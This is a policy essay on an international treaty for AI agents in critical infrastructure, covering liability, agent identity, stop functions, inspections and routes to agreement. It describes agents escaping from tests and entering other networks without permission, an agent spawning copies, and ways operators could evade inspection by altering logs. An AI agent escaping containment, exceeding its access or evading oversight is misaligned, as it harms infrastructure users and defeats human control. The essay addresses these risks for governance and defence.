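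Liability also has limits as a deterrent. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and act at unprecedented speed and scale. Compensation can pay for the damage in D, but it cannot replace a working way to stop the agent.

### Finding out whose agent did it

None of this helps if nobody can connect the agent to a company. Arbel and colleagues give an invented example set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to improve their home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

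Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every action by an agent to a human or company accountable for it. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can sanction the agent itself. They think the law will need both, because people cannot fully control agents that work independently for long periods.

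They propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Only actions carrying its secure digital certificate would count as its own, so they could be traced to the owners. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid liability for damages and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would eventually run out of resources and disappear.

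A treaty on infrastructure needs only thin identity, which links an agent to the company that ran it. A court needs that link to compensate D, but it doesn't need to decide whether 18 copies count as one agent. The A-corp also relies on competition to weed out bad organisations in the long run, which is too slow to protect a power grid. An A-corp that caused a blackout might not have enough money to pay for the damage, and its owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

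> *Illustrative wording:* Every highly capable agent shall carry a digital identity that can be traced to the company running it. Companies shall record this identity whenever one agent gives a task to another, and shall keep the records for two years.

The second sentence follows Srinivasan's (2026) proposal for logs at every handoff between agents and identity standards that connect agents to their developers. She notes that without the identity, even perfect logs cannot lead to the party responsible. She also considers several ways to divide liability, including a presumption that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. A court could use that presumption to decide how much each company owes after the victims have received their money. A UN instrument on small arms, which Pawlak and Géry discuss for other reasons, is a useful legal model because it commits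 states to marking weapons, keeping records and helping one another trace them.

Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes another proposal, by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, to attribute an agent's conduct to a person or company without making the agent a legal person. Courts would decide whether the agent's conduct should count as intentional by weighing five factors, including how far it departed from its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. This could help with hacking laws that require intent, but compensation under liability without fault does not require proof of intent.

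Attackers will remove the identity from their agents, and some agents will have no identifiable owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme from Harvard researchers that sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. No one may be accountable for an open model that thousands of people have copied and modified. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds deal with a similar problem at sea. They can pay for a spill even if nobody identifies the ship, provided the oil came from a tanker. A fund for agents could compensate D in the same way, but D would first have to prove that an agent was involved.

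### Defence and security research

Governments will insist on an exemption for their armed forces. Most existing AI instruments exclude defence so broadly that a civilian grid could lose protection whenever a military AI agent is involved.

> *Illustrative wording:* This agreement does not apply to agents that a state uses exclusively for national defence within its own military systems. The exemption ends if such an agent enters a civilian protected function in another state. Testing with the system owner's written permission does not breach the prohibition, but the duties to contain agents and report incidents still apply.

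The Early Notification Convention lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers of the time announced that they would. A similar promise about military agents would be easier to obtain than a legal duty. The main difficulty is that a government could call almost any agent in a power grid a matter of defence, so the military exemption depends on where the agent operates rather than who paid for it.

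The rule's exemption for security research would follow the Budapest Convention's exemption for authorised testing, which protects a tester who tries to break into a power company's network at the company's request. If the tester's agent entered another organisation's network, the tester would have to report it like anyone else.

### A technical annex

Definitions of terms such as "highly capable" will become outdated long before governments can renegotiate a treaty. One solution is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for one on AI, and Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September 2026. But each later agreement usually needs its own ratifications, which can take years.

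Civil aviation has a faster procedure. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can change the technical annexes to the Chicago Convention by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect within about three months unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot follow a standard must notify the organisation of the difference.

> *Illustrative wording:* A technical committee may propose changes to the capability thresholds, the list of fast actions, the reporting examples and the test methods. A change binds all parties 90 days after the committee announces it, unless one third of them object. The committee may not change the prohibition, the exemptions or the rules on liability.

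The last sentence matters because, without it, a government could be bound by a major new duty it had never agreed to. Even so, the line between technical and political changes is blurred. If the committee lowered the threshold for "highly capable", thousands more companies might have to keep records. The annex could require a longer period for changes that bring in new companies and a shorter one for urgent changes after an incident.

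### The grid example under the finished rule

Suppose all four countries have joined the treaty. The faulty sensor reports an overload, and the agent proposes to open the breakers on the link to D. The engineer in C has to check an independent measurement before approving this. A reading from D's end of the line shows no overload, so the engineer refuses and the breakers stay closed.

The treaty also has to work if the engineer doesn't follow the rule. Suppose the engineer has come to trust the agent and approves the proposal without checking it, and D loses power. The table shows what each party has to do.

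| Who | Before switch-on | During the fault | After the harm in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in A | Supplies the stop and keeps records of its tests | Helps the grid company if asked | Preserves its records |
| Data centre in B | Verifies who runs the agent | Keeps the servers running until the fallback is ready | Preserves the agent's logs |
| Grid company in C | Sets limits, requires approval for the link to D, tests the stop and buys insurance | Stops the agent, switches to conventional control and warns D's control room within two hours | Compensates victims and may claim a share from the company in A |
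| Government of C | Passes the law and supervises the grid company | Notifies D within two hours of the warning | Investigates the approval and answers D's requests |
| Government of D | Names a contact point that is always open | Asks B and C for help | Requests records, and its residents can sue at home |

D's grid operators will see the blackout long before the notice arrives, but they learn from the notice that the line is intact and that C can reconnect it. Stopping the agent does not close the breakers again. Staff in C and D have to agree on when to reconnect the line, because reconnecting it at the wrong moment could spread the disturbance.

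The grid company would clearly have to compensate people in D, whether or not the engineer was careless, because it let the agent control the link. Separately, the missing check breaches the conditions for permitted use, so C's authority can act on it. If an agent from a test in A had opened the breakers on its own, the company running the test would owe the compensation and would also have breached the prohibition.

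### A blackout the rule would miss

Suppose instead that 500,000 households in C use AI agents to charge their cars as cheaply as possible. The electricity price drops at midnight, and all the agents start charging within seconds. At 7 kilowatts per car, demand rises by 3.5 gigawatts. The first automatic reserve in continental Europe can cover a sudden imbalance of up to 3 gigawatts. If the grid has no other reserves ready, equipment may disconnect automatically, and part of D could lose power.

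The treaty would not apply to this, because a home charger is not a protected function and no agent entered a system without permission or controlled any part of the grid. Each agent did what its owner wanted. The agents may come from different providers and never have exchanged a message, so they would not count as a group that works together.

Negotiators could extend the treaty to any provider whose agents together control more than, say, 1 gigawatt of demand. But ten smaller providers could cause the same surge if their agents all responded to the same price. Ordinary electricity regulation may work better. Great Britain already requires new home chargers to add a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, so that they do not all start at once. However, owners can override the delay, and an agent told to find the cheapest electricity might override it for them.

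## Could states agree on such a rule and check that it is kept?

Dozens of governments have called for human control of AI since the break-ins of 2026, but neither of the two main declarations they signed is binding or mentions critical infrastructure. The United States and China signed neither, so a treaty that includes both looks unlikely in the next few years. A smaller group of states could agree on rules for the agents in their own power grids and check most of them. The group would have far more trouble with an agent that escapes from a test in a non-member country.

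### The September call and the Paris declaration

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes this as a call for binding international oversight, but the text Finland's president published does not contain the word "binding". Hindustan Times points out that the leaders did not specify any thresholds or create an agency or a compulsory testing scheme.

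Reports differ on whether France signed the Call. The list published on 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. It does not include French President Emmanuel Macron or the leaders of the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The Call stayed open to other leaders, so some may have joined later.

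Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the list was still being updated. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These are the nine countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Dutch government may therefore have listed participants as signatories, or the three may have signed after Canada published its list. Macron's later count of 18 heads of state and government shows that others joined.

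The French and Canadian texts also differ slightly in wording. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants want rapid results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian text omits verification. Canada published about an hour before France, so the omission may come from an earlier draft rather than an objection to inspections.

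The Paris declaration is more useful for governing agents than its critics suggest. Developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use", when most of the documented break-ins happened. But a developer has no control over an open model that a grid company runs on its own servers, and the promise does not include a fallback state. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. All signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and see value in classifying incidents the same way. But the text sets no deadlines for warnings and leaves open whether a new cooperation mechanism is needed.

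In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, argues that the AI safety declaration Canada joined will fail, as earlier voluntary commitments did, unless regulators follow it up. He does not object to the text itself.

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. An independent stop for grid agents would fit the first of these well. But G20 agreements are political commitments, so the compact would not be a treaty unless governments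 later turned it into one.

### The United States and China

The US government prefers voluntary commitments by companies. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 follows the same approach. Six American companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable and gives foreign governments no role.

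China is more open to international institutions, at least in its official statements. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It also stresses national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. Beijing might see a treaty drafted mainly by Western allies as such a group, particularly if the treaty restricted access to their markets.

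Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has given his own interpretation of why China would resist limits on its AI industry. He told an audience in New York that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and does not intend to miss this one.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the latter the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcements set no limits on agents, but a working incident channel could matter a great deal if an American agent turned up in a Chinese power grid, because the Chinese government might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

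A ban on entering another country's infrastructure would be harder for both to accept. In February 2024, American agencies accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of hiding in US infrastructure networks to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. Governments that want such access for their own intelligence services have a reason to favor a narrow ban and resist inspections.

### Singapore's convention and the legislators' declaration

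Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He wants testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggests an institution that would set technical standards, as the ITU does for telecommunications, and verify compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear activities. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a common international legal framework the same week.

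This is less than a formal proposal for negotiations. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan told reporters afterwards that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary. He called a lack of trust between countries the main obstacle and suggested starting with comparable tests and rapid reports of serious incidents. He also thinks it is too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

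Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, goes further and wants the General Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, according to Biometric Update. They argue mainly that countries without major AI companies are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure but have no say in how others build or release it. This fits country D in the grid example even better than country C, since D did not choose the agent at all.

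The 58 signatories are a tiny share of the world's legislators and cannot commit their governments. But most of them belong to bodies that would have to approve a treaty or pass laws to implement it, so their support could matter more at that stage.

### Is a new treaty needed?

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks politicians have misunderstood the problem, because they are losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology. Negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before. He told cash.ch that the EU and the US government could act immediately by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable. He expects the reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the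 billions.

*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, describes a related argument from international lawyers that international law already regulates AI adequately because many of its duties are broad and technology-neutral. For example, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states applies whether the danger is a mine or an AI agent. On this view, governments need only clarify how existing duties apply.

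A treaty could weaken existing duties. If governments negotiated special rules for agents, a state that refused to join could claim that general law had never covered agents. Companies could argue that whatever the treaty did not forbid was allowed. Careful drafting, such as a clause that leaves all existing obligations unchanged, would reduce this danger.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement should not wait. The European Commission already has the power to fine developers and can use it while diplomats negotiate. But existing law has gaps that enforcement cannot fill. Hacking offences usually require intent, and the EU's high-risk duties for infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. A large fine for a developer in A would not make the grid company in C connect its agent's stop function, and it would not give D a right to a warning.

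The reply to the lawyers' argument is that a general duty often does not tell anyone what to do in an emergency. In 1949 the Corfu Channel judgment established a duty to warn other states of a known danger, but the Soviet Union waited more than two days to announce the explosion at Chernobyl. The Early Notification Convention was more specific about whom to warn and what to tell them.

That convention also shows that negotiations need not take years. But governments had just experienced a disaster, they had existing guidelines to build on, and giving notice requires much less of them than changing how their power grids work. A short treaty on notification would therefore be easier to agree on than a complete infrastructure rule.

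### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding limit. In November 2026, after a week of talks among more than 120 countries, they agreed to continue for two more years, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and requires others to be predictable. Cordula Droege, one of its officials, stresses that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. A rule for infrastructure would similarly combine a few prohibitions with conditions for everything else. The weapons talks suggest that limiting the prohibitions in this way is not enough to get states to agree.

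A large part of the problem is that the forum decides by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Voting for a resolution is much easier than promising to give up a weapon, but the result shows how far the output of a consensus forum can be from what most states want. Supporters of an infrastructure rule would face the same difficulty in the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity, which also works by consensus.

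The comparison with the weapons talks has limits. Armed forces expect autonomous weapons to give them an advantage, but no government gains anything when a water company cannot stop its own agent, so states should find it easier to agree on an independent stop. The ban on unauthorized entry raises difficulties more like those in the weapons talks because it could restrict spying and preparations for war.

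### Four routes to an agreement

A resolution of the General Assembly could set up a committee to negotiate a treaty. The UN Convention against Cybercrime began this way in December 2019, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions, and governments adopted the text five years later. Every country has one vote, whatever its size, and a minority cannot stop negotiations from starting, but the majority cannot make the United States or China ratify the treaty.

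Governments could instead add a protocol to an existing convention. The Council of Europe's AI convention has the most suitable subject, but it needs more ratifications before it can enter into force. The UN cybercrime convention can have protocols only once at least 60 states have joined. It also deals with intentional crimes, which makes it a poor basis for rules on stop functions.

A coalition of willing states can move faster. Landmine talks in a consensus forum produced weak rules in May 1996. That October, Canada invited governments to return and sign a complete ban, and 122 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Members can also leave. Finland, one of the two countries behind the September call, left the treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

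The fourth option is to work through bodies that already regulate a sector. *International AI Institutions* calls this adapting existing institutions, and mentions the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. These bodies know their industries, and ICAO can already amend technical standards without a new treaty. Electricity and water have no comparable global body, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that are compulsory in the United States and most of Canada, and it could add requirements for agents.

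| Route | Who could take part | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly mandate | Every UN member | Cybercrime convention, five years from mandate to text | The main AI powers can stay out or weaken the text |
| Protocol to an existing convention | Mostly members of that convention | Protocols to the Budapest Convention | No suitable convention is ready |
| Coalition treaty | Any state that accepts the rule | Landmine ban, 14 months from invitation to signature | It does not bind states that stay out |
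| Sector bodies | Members of each body | ICAO's technical annexes | No world body covers electricity or water |

The coalition route suits an independent stop particularly well. The equipment is in the territory of the states that would join, so C can require its grid company to have a working stop whether or not the United States agrees. If D is also a member, it knows that its neighbour has the same duty. A coalition that included the EU could also bar infrastructure operators from buying agents that do not meet the standard, which would give American and Chinese providers a reason to comply.

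An agent that escapes from a test is much harder for a coalition to regulate. If A has not joined, nobody can use the treaty to inspect the test or order the company to contain the agent. The members could make access to their markets depend on how a company runs all its tests, including those abroad. This would only affect developers that want European customers, and it could lead to a trade dispute with the United States, which already objects to the EU's technology laws.

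Governments can therefore pursue several routes at once. A coalition could start with installed agents, while the United States and China use their incident channel to exchange warnings about escaped ones. NERC and ICAO could write the same requirements into their own standards. But each body may define an agent or an incident differently, so that a company operating in several countries has to report the same event in different ways.

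### What an inspector could examine

An inspector visiting a grid company can begin with the agent's permissions. The account settings and firewall rules show which breakers the agent can operate. The inspector can then read the logs, ask the company to stop the agent, and compare the company's incident records with measurements from the neighbouring grid.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
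|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which equipment the agent may control | Access that the company removed before the visit, or credentials the agent found elsewhere |
| Logs | What the agent did and who approved it | Actions that nobody recorded |
| Stop test | Whether the stop and the fallback state work | Whether staff would stop the agent in a real emergency |
| Incident records | Whether the company reported what it knew | Incidents that nobody noticed |

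A company that expects an inspection can alter its settings and logs beforehand. To make changes to the logs detectable without revealing their contents, the company can send the regulator a hash of each day's log that night. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter in the file produces a different string. If an inspector later recalculates the hash and gets the same result, the company almost certainly has not altered the log since that night. But a matching hash does not show that the log was complete when the hash was made.

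Stop tests need more care because a failed test could cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. The company can run the first test on a simulator and the next on a small part of the network when demand is low. Unannounced tests reveal more, but the inspector has to let the control room postpone one during a storm or a fault.

Secrecy limits all of these checks. A map of a power grid with its relay settings would be very useful to an attacker, so C will not want foreign inspectors to copy it. Logs may contain personal data or customers' business secrets. AI companies will want to protect their models and unpublished research, and a government may refuse access to any facility that its armed forces also use.

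The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for such conflicts, called managed access. During a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice, the host state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen areas. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For an AI agent, the company could let an inspector watch a stop test and examine a few randomly chosen commands without handing over a map of the grid. However, no state has requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has little record in the situations it was designed for.

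Tests at AI companies are the hardest to verify. Nobody can tell from outside whether a computer in a data centre is running a harmless chatbot or an agent with a path to the internet. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. With such access, an inspector could check a test network for open connections before the agents start. Fusco would also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep findings that could help attackers confidential. The companies and the US government might accept American evaluators long before they accept an international team that includes Chinese ones.

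### IAEA inspectors or ICAO auditors

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually refer to the IAEA. In most countries, its inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. The government declares what it has, and the inspectors count and weigh it, attach seals, install cameras and take samples. They aim to detect the loss of quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. After inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, governments negotiated an additional protocol that gives the IAEA wider access, including to some undeclared sites.

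Nuclear inspections work because nuclear material is scarce, hard to make and possible to measure. An AI agent has none of these properties. A company can copy it in minutes and change its permissions between two visits, and inspectors have no physical material to measure. The IAEA also carries out only about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. If 10,000 sites used agents and each had to pass a stop test every six months, inspectors would have to witness 20,000 tests a year.

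The comparison is also misleading because even the nuclear field has no international inspectorate that does what some people want one to do for AI in infrastructure. IAEA inspections are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, not to check whether power stations are safe. National regulators are responsible for safety. Their governments review one another's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the IAEA sends safety reviewers only when a country invites them.

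ICAO's approach is closer to what a power grid needs. Since 1999, ICAO has run compulsory audits of how well governments supervise aviation. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate laws, qualified inspectors, a functioning licensing system and a record of correcting the problems it finds. National authorities remain responsible for certifying and inspecting individual airlines.

An equivalent body for agents would audit C's energy regulator instead of every control room in C, but it could still make unannounced visits to a sample of sites. If one in five stop functions in a country did not work and the auditors tested ten at random, they would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.8^10). If only one in a hundred were faulty, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling can therefore expose a negligent regulator, but it will usually miss a single negligent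 company.

Aviation also shows that audits can miss a serious danger. The United States did well in ICAO's audits, yet its regulator had left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A regulator can have good laws and enough staff and still trust a provider too much, particularly if only the provider understands the product.

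ICAO's model is clearly more suitable for thousands of local deployments, while the IAEA's makes more sense for the few companies that train the most capable agents. There may be only a few dozen such companies, so inspectors could visit them often or even work there permanently. But the five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and at facilities they select. They may well insist on the same privilege for their AI laboratories.

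Both models would require countries to trust one another's results. Biometric Update notes that it is still unsettled whether countries would recognise one another's evaluations. Without recognition, the company in A might have to repeat its tests in every country where it sells its agent. If recognition were automatic, the company could choose the most lenient authority. Audits would help, because governments could choose to recognise evaluations only from authorities that had passed an audit.

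### What could follow a breach

Suppose C has joined the treaty, but auditors find that its regulator has never tested a stop function. The mildest response would be a deadline and technical help, which is appropriate if C lacks trained staff. If nothing changed, the auditors could publish the finding. In aviation, other countries have acted on published findings. After ICAO found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand reassessed its airlines.

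D could apply similar pressure through electricity, by importing less over the link until C's agents passed inspection or by keeping more reserve power ready in case the link failed. Either would cost D money too, so a small country that depends on its neighbour's electricity may have little choice. Other parties could also stop recognising C's certificates, but this would hurt the company in A only if it had relied on C's authority to approve its product.

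National authorities would act first against a company that breaks the rules. They could fine it, order changes or suspend the agent. If a provider repeatedly let agents escape, all the parties could bar it from supplying their infrastructure operators. Any order to withdraw products already in use should normally give each operator time to switch to its fallback.

Disputes between governments need a court or an arbitrator. The treaty could give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction, so that D could bring a case against C without first getting C's consent. Governments often avoid such clauses or withdraw from them after losing a case. The United States withdrew in 2005 from a protocol that let other countries sue it over the treatment of their arrested citizens, a year after Mexico won such a case. Governments might more readily accept compulsory arbitration limited to infrastructure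 disputes.

The United States and China, where most known agent developers are based, can each veto sanctions by the UN Security Council. The Council would therefore be of little use if either government failed to supervise its own AI companies. D would have to rely on its own countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation it owes to the responsible state. These must be proportionate to the injury, and they would work much better if D were a large market.
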